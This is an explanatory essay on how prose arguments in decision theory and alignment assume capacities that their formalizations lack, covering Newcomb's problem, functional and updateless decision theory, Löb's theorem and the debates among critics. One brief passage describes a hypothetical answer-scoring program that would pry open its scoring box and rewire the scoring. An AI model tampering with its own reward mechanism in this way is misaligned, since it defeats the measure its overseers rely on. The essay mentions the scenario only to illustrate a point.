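# How informal prose arguments in alignment theory conceal capacities their formalizations lack

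## What does it mean for a prose argument to assume a capacity?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people, and much of its theory treats those systems as agents in this sense.

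Writers in both fields often start with an argument in plain English. They describe an agent in an awkward situation, follow its reasoning, and conclude what agents of that kind would do. People imagine alternatives, predict each other and think about themselves without effort, so few readers ask how the agent does these things. Researchers who later tried to describe the agent in mathematics or code had to answer that question, and sometimes they couldn't.

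A capacity is anything an argument needs its agent to be able to do. The argument assumes a capacity when the agent uses it in the story but the author gives no procedure for doing so.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

Most agents in this literature choose by expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule as an instruction to take the action *a* that maximizes

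EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here x is the agent's record of observations, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. U(oⱼ) is a number for how much the agent values outcome oⱼ. The remaining term is the probability of oⱼ in the hypothetical scenario where the agent, having observed x, does *a*. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the hooked arrow, which stands for "if I did this, that would happen".

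Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early mathematical work on alignment, describe an agent who keeps a world-model, an internal representation of her surroundings. To decide, she alters the model once for each available action, to represent how the world would look if she took it. They call the altered model her hypothetical for that action and compare it to notes on scratch paper. She scores each hypothetical and takes the action whose hypothetical scores best.

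Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should alter her picture of the world when she considers an action. Suppose she can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who heard that she had taken the $1 would suspect a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But while she is still deciding, taking the $1 would just leave her with $99 less than taking the $100. Under evidential decision theory, she assumes she has learned that she took an action and updates her other beliefs to fit. Under causal decision theory, she imagines the action and its effects changed from outside and holds everything else fixed.

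For most everyday choices the two recipes agree. They come apart in the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, with dollars standing for utility:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
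|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent nothing, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin nothing | $1,000 each |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist treats the twin's choice as fixed. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so the theorist defects, the twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist treats cooperating as strong evidence that the twin will cooperate too, and so cooperates and gets $1 million.

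Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has already left when the agent chooses.

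If the agent treats her choice as evidence, taking only B has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. If she instead holds the contents of B fixed, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking only B, whatever the probability that B is full. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and the answers differ because the two agents constructed different hypotheticals before calculating. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to defend another method, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different answer.

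### What an ordinary verb can stand in for

A formalization restates an argument as definitions, theorems or a program, with every input and step specified. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, discuss a seemingly complete recipe that falls short of this standard: encode the preferences as a utility function, then evaluate the expected utility of running the agent. They point out that it doesn't specify which possible realities to consider, what probabilities to give them, or how to turn a model of the world into a score. Ray Solomonoff had answered all three questions in 1964 for a simpler task, in which a learner watches a stream of bits from outside and predicts the next one. In his solution, the possible realities are all the environments a computer could simulate, simpler ones get more weight, and the learner's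 score depends on its predictions.

The instruction "choose the move with the best consequences" leaves a lot unstated, but in chess a programmer can define every term. The moves are the legal moves, and the consequences are a tree of all possible continuations. To find the best move, the program starts from the finished games at the tips of the tree and works backward, assuming at each fork that the player to move picks the branch that is best for that player. Claude Shannon described this procedure in 1950. The instruction has a definite meaning even though no computer can build the full tree, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, relied on approximations to it.

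Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and asked what program would make it fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program must model the world, predict what would happen under various plans, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. There is a known brute-force method for the modeling step, much like Solomonoff's. It tries every program up to some length as an explanation of the observations, discards those that fail, and weights the rest by simplicity. But each remaining program is a black box. The machine can use it to predict what the sensors will register next, but cannot look inside it for carbon atoms to count. Nor is it clear what the machine should count once its physics improves and it stops describing the world in terms of atoms. "Rank the futures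 by diamond" makes sense as an English instruction, but Soares knew of no procedure that would carry it out, even with unlimited computing power.

Even the verb "choose" can assume a capacity that an agent lacks. Programmers write it as arg max, an operation that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates what this requires with Alexei, a character who plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and Alexei is outside it and can hold all of it in his head. The paper's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to improve and smaller than it. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one. To apply arg max to her situation, someone must first say where the function comes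 from, including its scores for the actions she will not take.

### Expense, hidden premises and missing capacities

The chess instruction fully defines a computation and leaves out only how much computing power it would take. Needing too much computing power is a real obstacle for an engineer, but faster machines or clever shortcuts can get around it. Soares separated such problems from those that nobody knows how to solve even by brute force. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask whether one could write the program if computing power were unlimited.

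A hidden premise is an unstated claim about the world or about the agent's goals. Newcomb's problem contains a small one. The predictor is described as 99% correct overall. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that the predictor guesses "both" every time. She is then right 99% of the time, but she never fills box B, so anyone who takes only that box gets nothing. The $990,000 figure requires a predictor who is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and also about people who take two. Yudkowsky and Soares make this condition explicit only when they work through the agent's reasoning. Everybody can understand the condition, one could test it with enough of the predictor's past cases, and the agent isn't missing any capacity.

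Alignment arguments also depend on larger premises of the same type. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the alignment company Conjecture, lists six that its author thinks researchers bring over from other sciences without noticing. One is that people can safely try a design, watch it fail and try again. Another is that they can study a system in a simplified environment without losing the features that matter. The post compares these with the common assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computation. Cryptographers state that limit and prove theorems under it. The author thinks the danger is in never considering such assumptions, and welcomes arguments that one of them holds.

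When a capacity is missing, there is nothing yet to test or speed up. For example, more hardware or more data about diamonds would not help with the diamond-maker's ranking step until somebody defines the operation.

In the twin dilemma, "we reason in the same way" is a premise about two people, which may be true or false of any given pair. The instruction "Suppose our shared reasoning came out the other way" assumes that the agent can do this, and needs an account of how she does it. A critic who attacks the premise, for instance by doubting that any two people are so alike, leaves this capacity unexamined.

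### Wishful mnemonics

Computer scientists worried about using psychological terms for programs long before alignment was a field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about colleagues who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and he called such names wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", in a passage that Mitchell (2021) reprints in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether he could persuade himself or anyone else that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

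Mitchell found the same habit forty-five years later. An IBM executive had announced that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher had described what the Go program AlphaGo "thought" during a match. She made the same criticism of benchmarks, since researchers had named some tests after reading comprehension or language understanding although programs could score well on them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. She accepts that insiders may mean such words as shorthand, but thinks the words influence the experts' own judgment too. Her complaint does not depend on how capable the programs of 2021 were or how capable their successors are, because a label is not evidence of the ability it names, even when the program has that ability.

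McDermott's remedy also works on prose. Rewritten his way, the instruction above becomes "G0034 each move, then take the one with the highest G0035". A chess programmer can fill in both blanks. The diamond-maker's programmer gets stuck on G0035, and Emmy's gets stuck on "take the one". Prose is harder to check in one respect, because a verb in a thought experiment may have no procedure behind it, whereas a skeptic could at least run McDermott's badly named loop and watch what it did.

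### Programs that contain themselves

It would be easy to conclude that the suspicious verbs are the self-referential ones, and that an agent which thinks about itself must be a muddle. For one form of self-reference this is wrong. Quining, a name that honors the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a technique by which a program contains and uses an exact description of itself. The obvious approach fails, because a program that quoted its own text in full would have to quote the quotation too, and so on without end. The trick is to store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. An English version runs: Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction. A 2016 preprint by anonymous authors, *Löb’s Theorem*, has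 the same thing in two lines of Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The symbol %s marks the gap, and repr(T) produces the quoted copy. Printing the text is the simplest use of this technique. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem guarantees that a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own text and use it in any computation. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to write an agent and a universe as two short programs that refer to each other. So an agent can know its own source code through a precise procedure, but that doesn't mean it knows what the code will do. An agent that tries to learn its next action by first running a full copy of itself will never act, because the copy also starts by running a copy.

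### Löb's theorem

An agent might avoid that regress by proving things about itself instead of running itself. A result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 applies to such proofs. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with the whole numbers. PA can express claims about its own proofs because Kurt Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers. The notation □P means "PA proves P".

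Mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true. One might expect PA to prove as much about itself, at least one statement at a time, in the form □P → P: if P is provable, then P. Löb showed that PA proves this only where it already proves P outright. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

PA can also prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□P → P) → □P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question about the status of a sentence that asserts its own provability. Such a sentence is provable, and therefore true.

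*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) shows how odd this is with the claim "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". The claim seems harmless, since PA surely doesn't prove that 1 + 2 = 5. But if PA could prove the claim, it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

A children's paradox supplies the intuition. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then, by what it asserts, Santa Claus exists. That is a derivation of Santa Claus from the truth of the sentence, which is exactly what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Formal systems escape the paradox because no such system can define truth for its own sentences. Many can define provability, and with "provable" in place of "true" the argument goes through, provided that one can get from "P is provable" back to P. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem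 grants that step:

1. Use the quining trick to build a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then P".
2. Suppose PA proves L. PA can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L, and from those two facts it derives P. Hence □L → □P, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
3. By hypothesis PA proves □P → P. Chaining the two gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L asserts, so PA has now proved L.
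5. Having proved L, PA also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

If P is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, wrote out the proof for a computer to check, so its correctness is not in question.

Alignment researchers cite Löb's theorem often enough that Patrick LaVictoire wrote a report for MIRI to explain why. His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, is that an algorithm runs into the same basic self-reference once the world it reasons about includes its own output. How much the theorem constrains a prose argument depends on what the prose meant. The theorem concerns proof inside one formal system. Yudkowsky's cartoon starts from people who trust Peano Arithmetic because it has never yet been wrong, and the theorem does not forbid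 that kind of trust.

### Four outcomes

When someone tries to formalize an argument, each capacity the argument assumes has one of four outcomes. A capacity is supplied if a definition or program does what the prose described, however much computation that takes. Two examples are self-description, which a program can achieve by quining, and choosing the best move in chess.

A capacity counts as supplied under narrower conditions if a procedure for it exists but works only with restrictions that the prose did not mention. Soares describes a box that displays scenes, asks questions about them and scores the answers. One can write a brute-force program that becomes very good at answering, as long as the box is indestructible. If the program can damage the box, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to involve prying it open and rewiring the scoring.

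A capacity is not supplied if nobody has produced a procedure for it or proved that none exists. The diamond-maker's ranking step had this status when Soares wrote. A capacity is shown impossible as stated if a theorem rules it out. For example, a consistent system such as PA cannot prove, for every sentence P, that P holds if the system proves it. We say "as stated" because a theorem rules out only what it describes, and a weaker kind of self-trust may still be possible.

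The last two outcomes are easy to confuse. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine then on tour, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board, so no mere machine could play. He was right that the Turk was a hoax, since it had a man inside, but he had mistaken a chess procedure that nobody had yet written for one that could not exist. Nobody wrote one until Shannon's paper of 1950.

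## Can an agent ask what would follow if its own decision procedure answered differently?

Functional decision theory (FDT) turns the twins' question into a general rule for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and outputs an action. To weigh an option, the agent supposes that the function outputs that option and works out what the world would then be like. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins compute this function, so each twin imagines either both cooperating or both defecting, and cooperates.

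A fixed function has only one output for a given input. If an agent supposes each possible output of her decision procedure in turn, all but one of her suppositions are therefore counterlogicals, or suppositions of something logically impossible. Functional decision theory (FDT) requires an agent who can reason from these to sensible conclusions about boxes and money.

### Predictors and lesions

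Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that would give what they considered the right answer in both Newcomb's problem, where they favor taking only box B, and the smoking lesion problem, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

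An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has an arterial lesion, while a causal agent smokes because smoking cannot give her one. Yudkowsky and Soares side with the causal agent in this case and with the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently make both choices, since a background process that her action cannot affect determines whether she has the lesion in one case and whether she gets the million in the other.

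Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the background processes differ, because Newcomb's predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. They call the relevant relation subjunctive dependence, and say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

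### The three equations

Write P for the agent's probability distribution, x for her observations, V for the value of the outcome and E for an expected value. The three theories then tell her to compute

EDT(P, x) = arg maxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = arg maxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = arg maxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The evidential rule conditions on the action as it would on any other piece of information. The causal rule also needs a graph G, whose arrows show what causes what, and Judea Pearl's do operator. This operator sets the action to a, follows the arrows from it to recompute whatever the action affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the same operation with one equation per variable. To intervene on smoking, one replaces the equation that determines whether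 the person smokes with a constant.

FDT applies the same surgery to a different variable. The expression inside do(...) is a label in the agent's model for whatever the FDT procedure outputs when run on that same model. Quining makes the apparent circularity harmless, because the agent can have a label for the output without knowing what the output is.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the evidential rule gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as worked out earlier, so an evidential agent takes one. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure in their evidential calculation, but their calculation for FDT has the correct $990,000.) The causal agent's graph has no arrow from his action to box B, so he takes both.

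The FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but she does it by setting the output of her decision function. In her graph, arrows run from that output to both her action and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" therefore raises the probability of a full box to 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" lowers it to 0.01.

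In the lesion problem, the evidential agent can reuse her whole calculation from Newcomb's problem by renaming the variables, so that "box B is full" becomes "alive". The causal agent can reuse his graph in the same way. Only the FDT agent needs a new graph, one with no arrow from the function's output to the cancer. She treats the two problems differently only because that arrow is missing, and it was Yudkowsky and Soares who decided to leave it out.

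### The missing operator

They would have preferred a version in which nobody has to draw the arrow. It uses an operator called true:

FDT\*(P, x) = arg maxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The `true` operator would take a logical sentence and update P to represent the scenario where that sentence holds. Given "my function outputs *two boxes*", it would work out for itself that box B is probably empty. But "Functional Decision Theory" concedes that "it's not clear how to define a true operator", and a footnote adds that ordinary conditional probability can't replace it, since nobody has a definition that works for false logical sentences. The paper therefore drops the operator and requires the agent's model to come with a graph that already shows how each logical variable affects everything else.

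They defend taking the graph as an input by pointing out that causal decision theory does the same. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence. They say it isn't clear that anyone can within Pearl's framework, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

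FDT can be programmed once somebody supplies the graph. But the agent in the story had no graph. She knew that she faced a good predictor and worked out for herself what would be different if she decided otherwise. FDT does not supply that capacity, and unlimited computing power would not help, because nobody yet knows how to write a program that turns a description of the world into the graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant they call FDT′ as a way around the impossible supposition. Let d be the function the agent really uses. The FDT′ agent imagines using each of a list of other functions in place of d, and copies the one that does best. She could have used a different function, so this supposition is not impossible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast by studying d. If the agent imagines using some function f while the rest of the world stays the same, the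 forecast doesn't change, and taking both boxes looks better. To change the forecast, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. She is then back to asking what would happen if d gave an output that it doesn't give.

Chris Leong proposed a similar replacement in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). If f really outputs a, one finds another function f′ that outputs b and resembles f in certain respects, then substitutes f′ into every process that is subjunctively linked to the agent. The imagined world is consistent because one never supposes that f itself outputs b. But somebody still has to say which processes are linked, which is the information the graph was supposed to contain, and Leong doesn't say which resemblances are required. He presents the scheme as an informal sketch for others to formalize.

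### A technical difficulty?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They say mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent would only need to handle questions like how a certain predictor's forecast would change, not every counterlogical. People do notice when others are predicting them and think about what follows.

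Their example from mathematics gives their argument less support than it needs. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can assign a probability to each answer and condition on either one, without supposing anything impossible given what she knows. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is in a harder position because, by their own account, she can follow her reasoning to its end and will be almost certain that she takes one box. If she becomes completely certain, "my function outputs *two boxes*" has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined. They criticize evidential decision theory for this same failure, since an evidential agent who is sure she will take a $1 bill cannot consider taking the $100 bill beside it.

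They come closer with Fermat's last theorem, which is known to be true. They say that if it were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. Mathematicians know something about what would follow, because the proof shows that a counterexample would give rise to an elliptic curve that cannot exist. But that argument ends in a contradiction, which an agent can't use to choose between boxes.

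The appeal to ordinary people is stronger. People who ask "what would she have expected of me if I were going to cheat?" often get useful answers, so some process in their heads produces them. But that process may not be counterlogical reasoning. They may be imagining a different sort of person, which involves no logical impossibility.

### Schwarz on impossible suppositions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it, and in 2018 he published his objections. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that he knows of no good model for supposing impossible propositions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including an explicit contradiction, and then conclude that there is no largest prime. From a mathematical falsehood everything follows. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would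 conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing then box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars, and also that it would contain a round square. (Agents that evaluate their actions by searching for proofs run into a relative of this problem, called spurious proofs.)

Schwarz's next worry applies even if the agent stops before she derives anything absurd. While she supposes that her function gives the wrong output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that it doesn't. She is then certain of some axioms but not of what they entail, so her beliefs no longer form a classical probability function. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from simpler conditions on preference, covers FDT as well as causal decision theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem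 assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

The philosopher William MacAskill repeated the worry about probability in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied in comments on the post by pointing to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything one's beliefs entail. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but Demski did not offer it as a definition of the counterlogicals, and he said that so far it had yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to the evidential one.

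Schwarz also asks what else changes when an agent supposes something impossible. Say FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT outputs A in the first problem, does it still output B′ in the second? If not, she may choose an act in the first problem because of what a different act would gain in the second.

Schwarz uses a case he calls Procreation to show how much can change when an agent supposes that its decision procedure answered differently. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT). If FDT recommended childlessness, he might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, whereas a causal decision theorist stays childless and happy. Defenders reply that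 the comparison is unfair because the father's choice depends on the FDT agent's procedure but not on the causal agent's. If each man's father had used the same procedure as his son, most of the causal agents would never have been born. But this reply requires a man who already exists to worry about whether he will have existed, which Schwarz finds absurd.

His own suggestion is a milder supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, so the agent no longer has to imagine anything impossible. It fits Newcomb's problem well, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent she sees. In the lesion problem, however, agents of the kind who smoke also tend to have the lesion, and the supposition doesn't specify whether the probability of having the lesion changes too, so the agent still needs to know which correlations to carry over.

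### When do two systems compute the same function?

MacAskill, who pressed this question hardest, points out that a predictor need not run or represent the agent's algorithm. She might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and have looked at the agent's passport. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favorite color. She need not be very accurate either, since with these payoffs an evidential agent favors one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%. On the natural reading of FDT, a prediction from a passport is only statistically correlated with the agent's choice, so the FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT agents would two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate the theory.

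Demski partly agrees. He thinks an FDT agent may reasonably two-box against such weak predictors, so he distinguishes evidential from functional Newcomb problems. He also thinks some of these correlations have a deeper source. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they reason about boxes. A Scot who imagines deciding differently might then imagine those Scots deciding differently too, although a change of 10% may be too small to alter the prediction. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) takes up this point and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to assume a predictor who works very differently from one who sorts people into categories. Without that assumption, it argues, FDT may lose a major argument in its favor.

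Besides the missing capacity, the critics have found a hidden premise about how the predictor works. The $990,000 that an FDT agent expects from taking one box depends on this premise, but the usual story gives only the predictor's success rate. The premise can be stated and checked, but nobody can state a precise rule for telling when it holds.

MacAskill's second objection concerns borderline cases. A physical process could, like the lesion, give people a tendency to one-box and also put money in their boxes. An FDT agent would treat this process as a correlate and take both boxes. But if the process grew more complicated by small steps until it amounted to a person making predictions, the recommendation would have to flip at some step. MacAskill finds it implausible that one small physical change could matter so much. Demski answers that every expected utility theory has such flips, since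 an option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1, and a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

An agent who is unsure whether the prediction depends on her decision function can also average over the two possibilities. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if it does and costs her $1,000 if it does not, so she should take one box whenever she gives dependence a probability above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. An uncertain FDT agent would therefore one-box over nearly all of MacAskill's sequence. This calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her function, which MacAskill denies in his third objection.

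MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that behaves like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". He thinks there is no fact about which algorithm each machine is "really" running beyond the physical processes and how we read them. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how someone reads the predictor's outputs.

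One reply is that the foreign machine works out the usual sum and then flips the sign, so both machines depend on the ordinary function. But one could equally say that our machine flips the sign of the foreign one's answer. The choice of description may not matter much, since either way each display determines the other, and an agent who imagines one changing should imagine the other changing too. MacAskill's further example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process can run a great many algorithms at once, because its physical states can be mapped onto computational ones in many ways. Under one such mapping, some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of box.

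Demski grants that a satisfactory account must rule this out, and he regards the lack of one as a big challenge for FDT. He suggests that the dependence could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. He also argues that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations a brain performs. He calls the general difficulty with counterlogicals "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning", provided that some other approach can avoid it. He doubts that any can, because if physics is mathematics, a causal decision theorist who imagines a different action is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. This argument may hold for a causal theorist who must reason about the whole universe, but for choices about boxes and cigarettes she can use Pearl's methods to find her graph, and the functional theorist has nothing comparable.

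The two sides also disagree about what it means for a decision theory to do well. In MacAskill's case called Bomb, an agent sees a live bomb in the left of two open boxes and can take the empty right one for $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box. The FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. Demski defends this choice because, judged before the prediction, agents who would take the left box almost always save $100. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Bomb illustrates this problem because the two sides measure performance from different moments. The case requires no exotic supposition, so it can count against FDT's standard of success but not against its account of counterlogicals.

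### Updateless decision theory

Demski judges a choice by the beliefs one held beforehand. This standard comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which is related to FDT but older. Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), on the forum LessWrong. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the theory's current name.

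Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that records everything it remembers and perceives, and it must output a string Y. It considers what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S would receive Y. The choice would also affect programs that call a logically equivalent subroutine instead, or that use only the first bit of S's output. Dai treats the physical universe as such a program, with S somewhere inside it.

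The AI has a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function U over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" provides a probability distribution over those runs, and the AI returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai doesn't say how the subroutine works. He calls reasoning under logical uncertainty an open problem and assumes the subroutine for now.

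His first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the AI may give the $100 away. On tails, a predictor adds $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have given the money away on heads. With a perfect predictor, an AI that gives the money away on heads averages 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and one that refuses keeps $100. Under most decision theories, the AI refuses once it has seen heads. Dai's algorithm gives the money away because it never discards the tails branch.

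Later versions choose a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, the sum runs over the possible execution histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best f once, before it looks at any input, and then follows it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent in the same spirit, as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs.

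This does supply the missing capacity for some problems. When the world is a short program that calls S by name, one can replace S with each possible mapping, run the program and compare the results, without supposing anything impossible. Demski says that UDT makes perfect sense for single-player games that one can write out as a tree of moves and chance events, but that it does not address games with several players or uncertainty about logic. The restriction matters for Newcomb's predictor because her program may contain no call to S to replace, if she has written her own model of the agent in different code or reaches her forecast by proving something about S. The algorithm must then use the mathematical intuition subroutine to work out that her forecast depends on S.

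Dai later grew less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. One is how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. Another is that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Such an agent can treat whether another program's output depends on its own as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans have no such access, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations. His question also weakens the appeal to human reasoners, because people don't examine their own code when they think about being predicted.

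A third item concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. If the agents are paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the causal agents do better because they defect against partners who mostly cooperate. The remaining four items concern values that refer to oneself (such as caring about one's own survival), races to make commitments first, reasoning about which observer one is, and game theory in general. Dai considered most of the seven "wide open".

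A commenter disagreed, arguing that infra-Bayesianism had made progress on all of these problems. In this theory of learning, an agent works with sets of probability distributions and guards against the worst distribution in a set. One version needs no access to source code and behaves much like UDT in Newcomb-like problems that an agent can learn from experience. Dai replied that he was still comfortable with the description "wide open". The commenter conceded that the problems were unsolved but maintained that UDT's basic intuition was sound.

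### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) continues the infra-Bayesian program and presents Newcomb's problem as a case where causal and evidential agents both misdescribe the causal structure of their environment. An agent that learns from repeated play can discover, without first deciding what the predictor computes, that one-boxers find full boxes. The agent in Newcomb's original problem plays only once, so it cannot learn this way.

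*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) recasts the theory's odd recommendations as something like cooperating with one's past self. This makes some of them easier to accept. In Newcomb's problem, it also removes the need for a counterlogical, because a commitment made before the prediction is an ordinary cause of it. The reframing helps less with twins who have never met, since neither twin's past commitments affect the other.

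Researchers who experiment with language models need a measure of similarity they can compute. For one of its tests, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives two models the same multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems and counts how often their answers match. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. The match rate is easy to obtain, but it is a correlation, like the one in the pink calculators example. Two models might agree on nearly every question for unrelated reasons, so we can't tell from the match rate alone whether one model's answer would change if the other's did.

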